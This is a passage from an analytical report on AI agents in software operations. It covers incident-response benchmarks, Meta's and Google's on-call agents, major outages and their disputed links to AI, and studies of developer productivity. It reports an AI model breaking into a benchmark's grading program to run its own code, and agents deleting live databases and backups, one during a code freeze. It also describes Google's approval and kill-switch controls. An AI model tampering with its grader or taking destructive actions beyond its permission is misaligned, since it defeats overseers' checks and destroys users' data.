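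Six simultaneous problems are realistic for a large company. Great Circle's *Area Command* (2026), written by a former head of incident management at Slack, says that half a dozen open incidents were not unusual on a weekday. However, each incident had its own team of responders, whereas SRE-Marathon gives all the problems to one agent. Its rate of one new fault every minute is also far above normal, and Tian and colleagues say they chose it to put agents under stress.

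The time limit also had a large effect. Each fault stayed active for only 4 to 12 minutes before the benchmark removed it. Even for the fastest method, the median successful repair came almost seven minutes after the fault began, too late for many of the faults. In Incident-Arena, by contrast, agents had an hour and made their first correct change after a median of 3.3 minutes.

Agents often chose the wrong remedy, so time doesn't explain all of their failures. ReAct took 46 actions across its three main runs with Kimi K2.5, and 44 of them targeted a service with an active fault that it never repaired. Fu and colleagues cite a similar result from another benchmark, R2Act, in which models proposed an invalid recovery action for 39.5% to 62.0% of the incidents they had diagnosed correctly.

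When Clark and colleagues repeated their tests with brief, harmless disturbances in the background, Claude Code's diagnosis rate fell from 72.6% to 62.6%, although its repair rate barely changed. Stratus's repair rate with Sonnet 4.6 fell from 78.5% to 61.1%. Agents tended to pursue the first odd thing they noticed, and some found evidence of the real fault but dismissed it as unrelated.

Using simple rules to group alerts can help agents diagnose and repair a running system. In SRE-Marathon, Keep-agent uses fixed rules to group alerts by the service they name, then asks a model for the cause and the repair. Another method has the model group the alerts as well. With Kimi K2.5, Keep-agent scored 41.3 and the other method scored 23.5. With GPT-5.6 Luna, they scored 31.3 and 8.2, respectively.

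Models that investigate longer don't necessarily find the cause. In a test on recorded incidents, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that GPT-5.5 averaged 31 steps per task and scored 46%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview averaged 83 steps and scored 30%. Models that investigated too long tended to mistake symptoms that appeared at the same time for the cause.

Incident-Arena's repair checks are stricter about side effects than SREGym's. Fu and colleagues also cite one of the few comparisons with people. In DBA-Bench (2026), human database administrators safely repaired 93.4% of the faults, and the best automated system repaired 17.9%.

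SRE-Marathon tries to measure whether agents leave users better or worse off than having no agent would, but the results are hard to interpret. One method took only five actions in three runs with Kimi K2.5, yet users had 24% more failed or slow requests than in the runs with no agent, though much of that difference may be due to chance.

### Agents on call at Meta and Google

Companies have begun to publish results from real incidents. Meta's Diviner investigates incidents and advises engineers, who decide what to do. Ghosh and colleagues reported in October 2026 that it had been used in several thousand incidents. Among investigations that could be scored, it found the exact cause in 45% and pointed engineers in a useful direction in 60%. Its exact-cause rate was 55% for hardware and network failures, 40% for faulty code releases and 25% for experiments that had gone wrong. A typical investigation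 took about 15 minutes, longer than any fault in SRE-Marathon was scheduled to last.

In teams that had given Diviner their own diagnostic procedures, incidents handled with it took about 52% less time from detection to mitigation, when the harm to users stops. In teams that hadn't, the reduction was at most about 10%. Engineers may have used Diviner on different kinds of incidents, so neither figure proves that Diviner caused the reduction.

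A controlled test on past incidents gives firmer but narrower evidence. Adding Diviner's procedures and tools to the same Claude model raised its score for identifying the exact cause by 11 points, to 30%, and roughly halved the time it took. This supports the earlier point about unwritten knowledge, because people had to write much of this material before the agent could use it.

Papapanagiotou and colleagues report a smaller effect from a randomised comparison at Google, where showing engineers an AI-written guess at the cause of an incident cut the average time to mitigation by 10%. Dashboards that gather the relevant evidence for each incident were associated with a reduction of about 44%, but only for the incidents they support.

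Google also lets an agent called AI Operator act on minor incidents without approval, but a person must approve critical operations. A separate control program tries out each proposed action without changing anything, checks for conflicts with other work and refers risky actions to an engineer. Engineers can also halt every agent at once with a "red button".

Such limits matter because an agent under pressure may use whatever access it has. In an early version of Incident-Arena, the researchers accidentally left out some submission instructions, and Claude Opus 5 broke into the grading program and ran its own code there.

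Google trusts AI Operator to change live systems without approval, which counts against the most literal form of the strong claim. But Google reports only that it has run on thousands of incidents, not how often it succeeds or causes harm, so we can't conclude that agents make such changes as safely as engineers do.

### Engineers who no longer handle routine incidents

If agents take over the routine incidents, people will be left with the hardest ones. InfoQ (2026) calls this the Leftover Principle and adds that engineers will have had less practice when a hard incident arrives. PagerDuty, which sells incident-response software, likewise expects engineers to lose the "easy" incidents that keep them familiar with a system.

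During an incident, an engineer who has left a service to an agent may miss a wrong-looking figure that an engineer who worked on the service last week might notice (Great Circle, 2026). The worry is older than language models. A talk published by InfoQ quotes a warning that automated systems may be relying on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations can't be expected to have.

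In *Can Claude Fix Itself?*, a talk on using Claude during real incidents, Palcuie, a reliability engineer at Anthropic, says that Claude is excellent at reading logs but struggles to tell a cause from something that happened at the same time. According to a summary of The Register's report on the talk, Claude mistook a broken cache for a lack of capacity. An engineer who knows the system might catch that mistake before the company wastes time adding servers.

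Papapanagiotou and colleagues disagree about the remedy. They think preserving manual skills artificially is counterproductive, and want engineers to set agents' limits and judge their work instead. But Google relies on human experts to verify the examples it uses to score its agents, and those experts presumably learned to judge repairs by making many themselves.

None of these sources measures how quickly engineers lose such skills, or whether reviewing an agent's work preserves them. As an inexpensive precaution, engineers could diagnose some minor incidents themselves before seeing the agent's answer.

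## Recent failures in live systems and their causes

After a real outage, engineers have to work out the cause, whereas benchmark researchers already know it because they planted the fault. The engineers' employer also decides how much to publish. Four sets of failures between July 2025 and November 2026 led to arguments about AI. In each case, the main questions are what changed, which safeguard should have caught the fault, why it didn't, and who said that AI played a part.

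### A July fix that failed in November

Microsoft 365 had an outage of 23 hours and 50 minutes on 12 and 13 November 2026, according to *The Great Exchange Online Outage of November 2026* (Redmond, 2026). Email was affected most. Press reports collected in *Microsoft Outage* (Tsai, 2026) describe disruption at hospitals, schools and police departments. Some doctors couldn't send patients updates about medication changes.

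A Windows fix that Microsoft installed in July caused the Microsoft 365 outage four months later. The fix was installed on Microsoft's network gateway, the servers that carry connections to Exchange Online (its email service) and many other services. It contained a latent defect, a fault that does no harm until particular conditions arise. *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the defect caused lock contention. A lock lets only one task at a time use a shared piece of data, so the others have to wait. At most seven running tasks can be waiting for a lock on a machine with eight processor cores, compared with 63 on a machine with 64 cores. The waiting tasks may use up processor time by repeatedly checking whether the lock is free.

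Load tests, which send a server heavy artificial traffic, should have exposed this. Microsoft ran them, but mostly on weaker machines with fewer cores, and the test traffic differed from real traffic, according to Office Watch's *Microsoft 365 outage* (2026). The fix would probably have passed a canary test too, since it ran worldwide for more than three months without trouble.

Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026; final version, 20 November) lists three conditions that together triggered the defect: planned maintenance had reduced capacity, traffic from Teams had moved to the Exchange Online gateway, and North American traffic was at its peak. Microsoft considers this combination normal and says it would have been harmless without the defect. The preliminary report of 15 November had attributed the missing capacity, nearly 14% of the total, to an unrelated fault the day before.

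When a server stopped responding, software automatically sent its traffic to the healthy ones. This normally helps, but it can also spread a failure. Suppose, as a simple model, that a gateway has 100 equal servers, each of which carries one unit of traffic at peak times and locks up above 1.25 units. With 14 out of service, the other 86 carry 1.16 units each, which is below the limit. If Teams then adds ten units in total, each server carries 1.28 and some begin to lock up. After ten have failed, the remaining 76 carry 1.45 each, so they fail too. By the time only 17 are left, each would have to carry about 6.5.

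In the model, the software could prevent this by rejecting traffic above 1.2 units per server. The 86 servers would then handle 103 of the 110 units, so about 6% of requests would fail instead of nearly all. At Microsoft, more than 80% of the gateway servers became unresponsive in less than two hours. Barriers between regions should have contained the failure but didn't, and the preliminary report gave no reason. Exchange Online also couldn't switch to a different gateway because of the amount of traffic.

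Restarting the servers didn't help at first, because waiting traffic overwhelmed them as soon as they came back. The Microsoft executive Charles Lamanna explained, in a post that Constantin quotes, that rollback, staged release and feature flags couldn't quickly undo the change either. After several months, even the previous version is likely to contain the same defect. A team that follows Hodgson's advice would also have removed any release flag within a week or two. Microsoft's engineers had to write an update that restored the old behaviour of the Windows code. They began installing it at 07:20 UTC on 13 November, 15 hours after the outage began, and brought servers back in batches.

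In a statement on 13 November, quoted in *Microsoft 365 Outage* (Millward, 2026), Microsoft called the failure "a technical issue not related to cyber or AI / agents" and attributed it to an earlier upgrade of network capacity. Two days later, Microsoft traced it to the July fix. The denial rules out an agent having broken the servers, and the natural reading is that AI had nothing to do with the fix either. However, the statement doesn't explicitly address whether a programmer used an AI tool to write the fix.

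A commentator Tsai quotes blamed the departure of experienced engineers who knew how Microsoft's systems work. Naur made a similar argument about programmers' understanding of a program. An engineer who knew the gateway well might have objected to testing on smaller machines, but the commentator offered no evidence that the team that released the fix lacked such knowledge.

### Hurried patches at banks and the NSA

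There were more outages the following week at Bank of America, Wells Fargo and JPMorgan Chase, and in an internal communications system at the US National Security Agency (NSA), according to *'A failure of implementation'* (Forlini, 2026). One explanation was that AI models had found many security flaws, engineers had rushed to patch them, and some of the patches had broken the systems.

Slashdot's *Bank CEOs, NSA Tell Congress That AI-Driven Patches Are Behind Outages* (2026) quotes a Washington Sun report, based on three sources, that bank executives and the NSA had told members of Congress that AI-driven patches were causing outages. Crosscheck's fact-check, *Did Bank CEOs and the NSA Tell Congress AI Patches Caused the Outages?* (2026), examined three claims and judged two unproven and the third misleading. Six days later, Bank of America's chief executive, Brian Moynihan, publicly attributed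 the outages to patching, according to Betz's *Bank of America CEO explains what is behind recent banking tech outages* (2026).

These statements differ in how directly the speakers could know what had happened:

| Who | When (2026) | What they said | Responsible for an affected system? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank of America's chief executive | 24 November | Real-time AI cybersecurity patching was causing recent banking glitches | Yes |
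| JPMorgan and the NSA | By 18 November | Official explanations that, according to Crosscheck, contradict the patching account | Yes |
| A spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner | By 18 November | Botched patches were linked to the NSA and bank outages | No |
| Three unnamed sources | By 18 November | Bank executives and the NSA had told Congress that patches were to blame | Unknown |
| The chief executive of Palo Alto Networks, a security company | By 18 November | A "deluge of patches" caused some of the recent outages | No |

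The patching explanation is therefore well supported for Bank of America, but the cause of the outages at JPMorgan and the NSA is still disputed. Moynihan was speaking about recent glitches in general and didn't say which patch failed or how.

It is also unclear what AI did, since "AI patching" could mean that AI found the flaws, wrote the patches or installed them. People seem to have done much of the patching at Bank of America, which disclosed in October that it had hired 1,000 contractors, in addition to 3,000 internal staff, to patch flaws exposed by Anthropic's Mythos model. If the patching explanation is right, AI may have contributed to these outages without writing any of the faulty code.

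The usual safeguards against a bad patch are testing and staged release. Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance told Forlini that teams don't always have time to test every update fully, because there are so many and attackers can exploit known flaws. A congressional official quoted in Tangermann's *Banks and the NSA Admit That Yes, It Was AI* (2026), also giving a second-hand account, described organisations installing many patches at once, "more than the system was designed for".

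Skipping a test can be a reasonable decision. Suppose testing a patch for d days reduces its chance of causing an outage by r, and attackers have a chance h of exploiting the unpatched flaw each day. If an outage costs O and a break-in costs B, the test is worth the delay when:

r × O > d × h × B

For example, three days of testing might cut the chance of an outage from 1% to 0.2%, a reduction (r) of 0.8 percentage points. If the daily chance of an attack is 0.1%, waiting those three days adds about 0.3 percentage points to the chance of a break-in. Testing is then worthwhile unless a break-in would cost more than about 2.7 times as much as an outage. If AI tools raise the daily chance of an attack to 1%, testing is worthwhile only if a break-in would cost less than about a quarter as much as an outage. At a bank, a break-in would probably cost far more than that.

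The formula applies to one patch at a time, so it leaves out how hard it is to trace a failure when a team installs 50 together. It also allows only two options, testing a patch or installing it everywhere. The team could instead install it immediately on the machines that attackers can reach most easily and test it before updating the others.

Amit Shah, who runs InstaLILY AI, told Forlini that AI may find a flaw without knowing what else will break when someone fixes it, and that the person approving the patch doesn't see the affected systems. Similarly, someone changing the checkout in the ten-year-old shop could break its refund program. Shah and the other company heads Forlini quotes didn't identify a bank whose patches had failed this way, so their comments don't establish what happened that week.

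### Two accounts of Amazon's outages

Amazon's retail website had four high-severity incidents in one week in early March 2026, according to the Financial Times. In one, shoppers couldn't check out, view their accounts or see prices for about six hours. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) covers the newspaper's account and Amazon's reply.

The Financial Times saw two versions of a document Amazon had prepared for a meeting about the outages. The first listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern of incidents going back to the third quarter of the previous year. Someone removed that reference before the meeting. CNBC obtained a note in which Dave Treadwell, a senior vice president, wrote that Amazon hadn't fully established best practices and safeguards for using generative AI. He planned to add "controlled friction" to changes in the most critical parts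 of the shop.

In its published reply, Amazon said that the incidents were unrelated to one another and that only one involved an AI tool. In that incident, Amazon said, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that the tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. None of the incidents, according to Amazon, involved AI-written code or its cloud computing business, AWS. Amazon also denied introducing new approval requirements for engineers who use AI tools, and said that the Financial Times had corrected some of its initial claims.

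Some of the apparent contradictions come from differences in wording and in the periods covered. An engineer who follows an AI tool's advice and makes the change by hand has made an AI-assisted change that contains no AI-written code. The deleted reference concerned incidents over several months, while Amazon's denial concerned outages in a single week. Treadwell's "controlled friction" may also be consistent with Amazon's denial of new approval rules, if the extra checks apply to every critical change, whether or not an engineer used AI.

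Amazon may have deleted the reference because further investigation showed it was wrong, or because it was embarrassing. A public list of the earlier incidents and their causes would help show which.

In the one incident that Amazon linked to an AI tool, someone should have marked the wiki page as outdated or removed it, and the engineer should have checked the advice against the current system. The more important safeguard was a limit on the blast radius, the number of users or servers that one mistake can affect. Amazon said its systems allowed the engineer's error to have a broader impact than it should have, but it did not describe the change itself.

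Amazon's conclusion that the cause was unrelated to AI is only partly convincing. The engineer might have made the same mistake after reading the wiki page without a tool. But a person looking at the page might have noticed that it was five years old or mentioned a server that no longer existed, and a tool's summary can leave out such clues. Tools that summarise internal documents could show the date of each page they rely on. This would take little work, though a page's age is not always a reliable guide to its accuracy.

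### Agents that deleted live databases

AI's role is clearest in two cases where an agent deleted a live database. Jason Lemkin reported the first, on Replit, in July 2025. It happened during an explicit code freeze, according to *AI Is Writing Code Faster Than We Can Read It* (Woodruff, 2026). In the second, in April 2026, an agent deleted a startup's production database and every backup of its storage volume in nine seconds, with a single request to the service that held them.

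In both cases, agents that already had access to live data used that access destructively. Neither failure came from a new version of a program, so a code review or a canary release would have made little difference. The missing safeguards were limits on what the agents could do and copies of the data they couldn't reach.

An instruction not to change anything, like the ones Lemkin gave, affects what a model is likely to do, but the database doesn't read it. It checks the permissions of whichever account sends a command. The ten-year-old shop could give its agent an account with these permissions:

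`GRANT SELECT, INSERT, UPDATE ON orders, order_lines TO agent;`

If the account has no other rights, the database will refuse a command to remove either table or any row in it, whatever the agent has decided to do. But the agent could still ruin the shop's records with a permitted command:

`UPDATE order_lines SET list_price = 0;`

This would set every price the shop has recorded to zero. For most investigations, the agent needs only SELECT, the permission to read data. When it has to write a program that changes many rows, it can work on a copy of the database. A person can then check the results and run the program on the live data.

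Permissions can also fail if the agent finds the credentials for a more powerful account. Developers often store passwords and access keys in files for their programs to use, and an agent searching the project may find them. Keys for the live system therefore need to be stored where the agent can't read them. Replit's separation of development from production addresses this problem.

Backups limit the loss when every other safeguard fails. Suppose the shop copies its database at 2 a.m. each day and an agent deletes the original at 5 p.m. The shop would lose 15 hours of orders, or about 4,500 if its 7,200 daily orders arrive evenly. It could probably reconstruct many of them from payment records and confirmation emails. If the agent can also delete the backups, the shop could lose ten years of orders.

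In the April 2026 case, one request deleted both the database and its backups. It would be safer to keep at least one backup under a separate account, with no key that the agent could use. The storage service could also keep deleted data for a week before erasing it, which would give people time to notice the deletion. Asking a person to confirm each deletion would help too, as long as the agent couldn't confirm it itself.

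The agents were the immediate cause of both deletions, but an engineer with the same access could have done the same damage with a typing mistake. People had given the agents that access or left it available to them. The deletions are therefore good evidence that teams shouldn't rely on instructions to restrain agents, but little evidence about whether agents can safely change live systems when people have set proper limits.

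### Tracing an outage to AI

The phrase "AI caused the outage" can mean that an AI tool wrote faulty code, gave an engineer bad advice, carried out a destructive command, or found security flaws that people then patched too quickly. A company can truthfully deny one of these without ruling out the others, as Amazon's reply shows.

Known outages caused by AI-written code seem to be rare. Woodruff, who thinks developers are shipping more code than they can properly review, concedes that critics can't attribute any outage to AI-written code, including the November outages and the incidents at Amazon.

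Few outages have been traced to AI-written code. Such code may rarely cause them, perhaps because teams use it mainly for low-risk changes or check it more carefully, but poor record-keeping could also hide cases. Version history normally records who submitted a change, but doesn't reliably show whether a person or a model drafted each line. An engineer may also edit a model's suggestion until nobody can easily say who wrote the faulty part. If a latent defect appears only months later, as Microsoft's did, the engineer may no longer remember whether the model wrote it.

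Woodruff cites a tracker that lists 19 significant outages at four large cloud companies so far in 2026, most of which began with a change. Suppose AI-written code caused 30% of them, but companies disclosed this in only one case out of ten. Each outage would then have a 3% chance of becoming publicly known as an AI case:

chance of no known AI case in 19 outages = (1 − 0.03)^19 ≈ 56%

If AI-written code had caused 30% of the 19 outages and companies disclosed its role one time in ten, there would be a more than 50% chance of hearing of no such case. If companies always disclosed it, the chance would be 0.7^19, or about 0.1%. Both rates are assumptions, not measurements. But unless companies usually disclose how faulty code was written, a lack of known cases is only weak evidence that AI-written code rarely causes outages.

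Companies also have reasons to favour particular explanations. Microsoft and Amazon sell AI tools, so they would prefer customers not to blame those tools for an outage. A security company may benefit if customers believe they need help with a large number of patches. These interests are a reason to look for technical details that outsiders can check, though they don't prove that a statement is false. Microsoft's final report contains more of these details than its first statement did, and the changes between versions show why readers should be cautious about early explanations.

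The strong claim about agents also needs a fair comparison with people. Knight Capital's failure happened long before coding agents existed. If people wrote Microsoft's July fix, as Microsoft's denial suggests, their change passed load tests and ran worldwide for more than three months before causing one of the largest outages in the history of Microsoft 365. Showing that agents are worse than engineers would require knowing how many changes each made and how much harm those changes did, allowing for differences in risk. An agent's mistake in a live system isn't enough evidence, and neither is a list of outages, which includes only the changes that went wrong.

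Companies could make such comparisons easier by recording whether AI suggested, wrote, approved or carried out each change, and including that information in their incident reports. Meta already makes a similar comparison for its automatic reviewer. Without such records, researchers can still look for a rise in incidents among teams that use AI heavily, although other differences between the teams may explain any rise they find.

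## Whether faster coding becomes faster delivery

A company that pays for coding agents wants its customers to get working software sooner or more cheaply. Benchmarks don't measure this, because they stop when the agent submits its work. Some researchers have therefore timed developers at their own jobs, with and without AI, and others have tracked how much of the extra code reaches users.

### Timing developers with and without AI

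Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, report a randomised trial that METR ran between February and June 2025. Sixteen developers completed 246 tasks in open-source projects they had worked on for five years on average. The projects averaged more than a million lines of code. A simulated coin flip decided whether the developer could use AI on each task. Developers who could use it mostly chose Cursor, an AI code editor, with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The researchers calculated:

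S = (average time with AI allowed ÷ average time without AI) − 1

Tasks took 19% longer with AI than without it. The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed that it had cut it by 20%. According to O'Reilly's *Coding was never a bottleneck*, surveys that ask developers how much AI helps them should therefore be treated with caution, including one in which Anthropic's own engineers reported a 50% boost.

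Becker and colleagues found some likely reasons for the slowdown. The developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions and spent 9% of their time checking and cleaning up its output. They lost more time on the tasks they knew best. The researchers thought small greenfield projects might still gain a lot, but the trial didn't include any.

METR began a larger study in August 2025, with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, give the results:

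| Group | Change in completion time | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025, 16 developers | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Late 2025, ten of the same developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Late 2025, 47 new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

In METR's second result, tasks took 18% less time with AI, so these developers worked about 1.22 times as fast. METR calls this "a speedup of −18%", which some summaries have misread as a slowdown. Both of the later intervals include zero.

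METR considers the new figures unreliable and probably too low. Many developers no longer wanted to do half their work without AI, and the pay cut from $150 to $50 an hour probably put off others. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they held back some tasks because they might have to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without. Another finished none of the tasks for which the coin flip ruled out AI. Developers also struggled to record their hours when they did something else while an agent worked.

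In *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, the outside analyst TFD (2026) tried to estimate how much the missing tasks matter. TFD found a speedup of 6% overall, 12% on tasks where the developer had expected AI to save at least an hour, and about 25% for the developer who gained most. If half of the tasks and developers were missing, and their speedups would have been about as large as the best in the data, the overall speedup would be about 20%. TFD chose assumptions that favoured a large effect, but no adjustment of this kind can recover missing tasks like the one that would take 20 hours without AI.

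METR reasonably thinks that AI probably sped developers up more in early 2026 than in early 2025, although its data are only very weak evidence of how much more. The 19% slowdown was measured with tools from early 2025, so it would be misleading to quote it as a description of current agents.

The later study also gives a rough check on whether AI helps more with newer code, because the new recruits' projects included smaller, less mature and more greenfield ones. In the raw results, the recruits saved 4% of their time, while the original developers saved 18%. But the intervals around these estimates overlap heavily, and the original developers had already practised with AI tools in the first trial. The study therefore neither supports nor rules out the idea that newer projects gain more.

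In November 2026 METR piloted a method that doesn't require anyone to work without AI. In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to make the same script run faster, using either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what Opus 4.6 users achieved in eight, a speedup of 1.8 times. This suggests that a measurement from late 2025 may already be badly out of date, though it doesn't show how much faster either model is than working without AI.

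### What the Stanford data say about old and new code

The most often quoted figures for new and old code come from a Stanford research group. *Will AI Replace Software Engineers* (Denisov-Blanch, 2025) describes the group's data, which cover the version histories of more than 600 companies with over 100,000 engineers. The group bases its measure on how a panel of experts judges the work. It doesn't count commits (saved sets of changes) or pull requests, because tasks vary in size and an engineer who fixes an AI's bugs produces more of both. By this measure, Denisov-Blanch reports gains of up to 40% for simple tasks on new projects, but only 0–10% for complex tasks on existing ones.

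That comparison changes two things at once. Summaries of the study also give the other two combinations:

| | Simple tasks | Complex tasks |
|---|---|---|
| New projects | 30–40% | 10–15% |
| Existing projects | 15–20% | 0–10% |

At the midpoint of each range, the gain from AI is 50–60% smaller in existing projects than in new ones, and 64–71% smaller on complex tasks than on simple ones. Engineers gained more from AI on simple changes to old code than on complex work in new projects. So the age of the project seems to matter, but the difficulty of the task matters at least as much.

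The study has several weaknesses as evidence about agents. Engineers weren't randomly assigned to use AI, and those who adopted it may differ from those who didn't. The lowest figure is the least certain. *Does AI Actually Boost Developer Productivity?*, AI Engineer's summary of Denisov-Blanch's talk, calls it "indicative". The data end in 2025, before the models that Majors credits with the turning point. The data also don't separate old code that is in use from old code that isn't.

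According to the same talk, engineers seemed to produce 30–40% more code with AI, but the gain was only 15–20% after subtracting the time they spent fixing that code.

The link with age is less clear in a study of open-source projects. *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (Agarwal, He and Vasilescu, 2026) compared projects that began accepting agents' pull requests with similar projects that didn't. Commits rose by 36% in 401 projects with no sign of earlier AI tools, but by only 4%, which could easily be chance, in 167 projects that already used AI code editors. The projects that gained more were slightly older, with a median age of about three years, but they were also smaller and less popular. Their larger gain may come from their size or from not having used AI tools before, and the study can't separate the two. Code complexity rose by about 35% in both groups.

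### From lines of code to releases

Faster coding benefits users only when the code is released. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub to see how much of the extra code was released. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from a year earlier, when fewer people had such tools, and compared how the two developers' work changed 21 to 30 weeks after adoption.

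They studied autocomplete, which suggests code as a developer types, agents that work alongside a developer, and agents that work alone and submit their own pull requests:

| Output | Autocomplete | Agents working with a developer | Agents working alone | All three together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | +228% | +741% | +658% | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | +51% | +187% | +52% | 3.9 times |
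| Commits | +36% | +109% | +34% | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% | +72% | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% | +14% | 1.5 times |
| Releases | +10% | +20% | Not measured | 1.3 times |

The last column adds up effects from different groups of developers. Some adopted autocomplete in 2022 and others adopted agents in 2025, so the researchers did not observe the 17.3-times effect in any one developer.

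Developers may adopt a new tool just as they start a busy period, which would make the tool look more useful than it is. Demirer and colleagues checked for this by applying their method to two tools without AI. A paid GitHub subscription had no lasting effect on commits, and commits rose 23% after developers adopted Docker, which packages programs so that they run on any machine. Both effects are far smaller than the 109% rise for agents working with a developer.

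The researchers explain the shrinking gains with a model in which each stage combines the output of the stage before with human work. If the earlier stage produces A times as much and the human work stays the same, the output of the next stage grows by a factor of:

G = [θ × A^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1) ÷ σ

Here θ measures how strongly a stage depends on what it receives, and σ measures how easily more of that material can replace human work. The values that best fit the autocomplete data are θ = 0.75 and σ = 0.25, which make ρ equal to −3. Autocomplete multiplied lines of code by 3.28, so for files the model gives:

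[0.75 × 3.28^(−3) + 0.25]^(−1/3) ≈ 1.54

It predicts 54% more files, and the researchers observed 51%. Repeating the calculation for the other four stages gives 9% more releases, close to the observed 10%.

In this model, even unlimited free code would also raise releases by only about 9%, so autocomplete had already delivered nearly all the benefit of faster typing. The 20% rise for agents therefore suggests that they help with later stages too, although it comes mostly from Claude Code users, whose releases rose by 29%. The rise for the other two tools was close to zero. The model is also too strict in holding the human work at each stage fixed, since a developer who spends less time writing code can spend more time reviewing it.

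The release count treats a release with ten new features the same as one with a single bug fix, so the amount of new software reaching users may have grown by more than 30%. The averages also give occasional programmers as much weight as busy ones. Among users of agents that work alongside a developer, commits rose by 217% for the least active quarter and 62% for the most active. The data cover only public projects, which leaves out most of the live systems that companies run.

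Demirer and colleagues also looked at app stores, where most new releases are greenfield work. Through early 2025, between 30,000 and 50,000 new iPhone apps came out each month. In April 2026, about 100,000 did. This is good evidence that AI has made it easier to build and publish new products. But the total number of ratings that new apps received in their first three months didn't rise, and the share with fewer than ten ratings grew from 79% to 86%. The extra apps may be worse, or people may not have found them yet.

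### What happens inside companies

Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, cover the private companies that the GitHub study misses. They use data from 718 firms that track engineering work with a tool called Jellyfish. After a firm adopted agents, its engineers wrote 30% more lines of code and submitted 23% more pull requests. But the number of finished tasks, which count only once the code is in production, didn't rise significantly, and the estimates rule out an increase of more than 12%. Chen and Stratton also checked whether the tasks had grown, which would have hidden a real gain, and found no sign that they had.

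They trace the missing gain to code review. After firms adopted agents, reviews took longer and drew more comments, and reviewers sent back a larger share of the changes. But in January, when Jellyfish described an early version of the study, code quality didn't seem to be suffering. The August version separates agents from simpler AI assistants, which may explain the difference.

A small increase in submissions can cause a long delay if reviewers are already busy. In the simplest model of a queue, where pull requests arrive at random and vary in how long they take to review:

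average time in review = 1 ÷ (reviews the team can do per week − pull requests submitted per week)

Suppose the ten-year-old shop's team can review 25 pull requests a week and submits 20. A pull request then spends an average of 1 ÷ (25 − 20) weeks in review, or one working day. If agents raise submissions by 23%, the team submits 24.6 a week and the average rises to 1 ÷ (25 − 24.6) weeks, or two and a half weeks. If agents' code also takes 5% longer to review, the team can review only 23.8 a week, and the queue grows without limit. A real team would respond as the queue grew, perhaps by reviewing less carefully.

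Less careful review should lead to more failures in production, and surveys suggest that failures have increased. DORA, Google's research programme on software delivery, asks thousands of professionals about their teams each year. According to RedMonk (2025), teams that used more AI delivered software more slowly in the 2024 results but faster in the 2025 results. DORA's *2025 State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025) still found that their releases were less stable. Its nearly 5,000 responses show only a correlation and depend on people judging their own teams.

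DORA's 2026 report on the return on investment in AI models the instability as a rise in the share of changes that fail, from 5% to 6%, according to *The J-Curve Is Not a Waiting Game* (2026), a blog post about the report. If a team also goes from 100 changes a month to 120, its failed changes rise from 5 to 7.2 a month and its successful changes from 95 to about 113. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much each failure costs.

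The post also reports that incidents per pull request rose by 242% and incidents per month by nearly 60%. These figures are hard to reconcile. If both described the same teams, the number of pull requests would have fallen by more than half, but most other studies found a rise. The two figures may be averages over different groups of teams, and they shouldn't be combined with the 5% and 6%.

Faros AI, which sells software for finding bottlenecks in software delivery, reports in *Key Takeaways from the DORA Report 2025* that developers using AI completed 21% more tasks and merged 98% more pull requests, while their organisations delivered no faster. Some summaries attribute these figures to DORA, but they come from Faros AI's own data.

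Tunguz, an investor, cites later Faros AI data on 22,000 developers, who finished large pieces of work 66% faster and had 54% more bugs each. If they also finished 66% more of that work, each piece had slightly fewer bugs than before. Tunguz also offers Replit as a counterexample to the review bottleneck. It reportedly doubled its team and tripled each engineer's output without longer reviews or more incidents. Replit sells a coding agent, so it has an interest in reporting this. If the account is right, its engineers either spend far more of their time on review or have automated much of it.

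### The arithmetic of a bottleneck

If coding takes up a share s of the time needed to deliver a change, and it becomes k times faster while everything else stays the same, then:

overall speedup = 1 ÷ (1 − s + s/k)

Dubach (2026) puts coding at 25–35% of the work of developing software. Suppose a change to the ten-year-old shop takes ten working days, three of them for coding. The other seven go on agreeing what the change should do, reviewing and testing it, and releasing it in stages. An agent that codes five times faster cuts the three days to 0.6, so the change takes 7.6 days:

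1 ÷ (0.7 + 0.3/5) ≈ 1.32

Even if coding took no time, the change would still take seven of the original ten days, so delivery could be at most about 1.43 times as fast (10 ÷ 7).

Extra work at the other stages can cancel the gain. The agent saves 2.4 days of coding, but if its code needs another 2.4 days of review and repair, the change still takes ten days.

A new shop that hasn't opened yet has fewer of these other stages. There are no other teams to consult, no old orders to convert and no customers to protect with a staged release. Suppose coding takes eight days out of ten. The same agent, again five times faster at coding, now gives:

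1 ÷ (0.2 + 0.8/5) ≈ 2.78

The agent codes equally well in both shops, but the new shop gets its change almost three times as fast and the old shop only a third faster. Engineers who compare the two, or researchers who measure only delivery times, could easily conclude, wrongly, that agents can't handle old code.

### The cost of a mistake

Companies may also have good reason to keep agents away from a live system even if they are equally skilled at both kinds of work. Suppose an agent can make a change for $400 less than an engineer, but is slightly more likely to cause a failure. Using the agent pays off on average if:

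extra chance of failure × cost of a failure < $400

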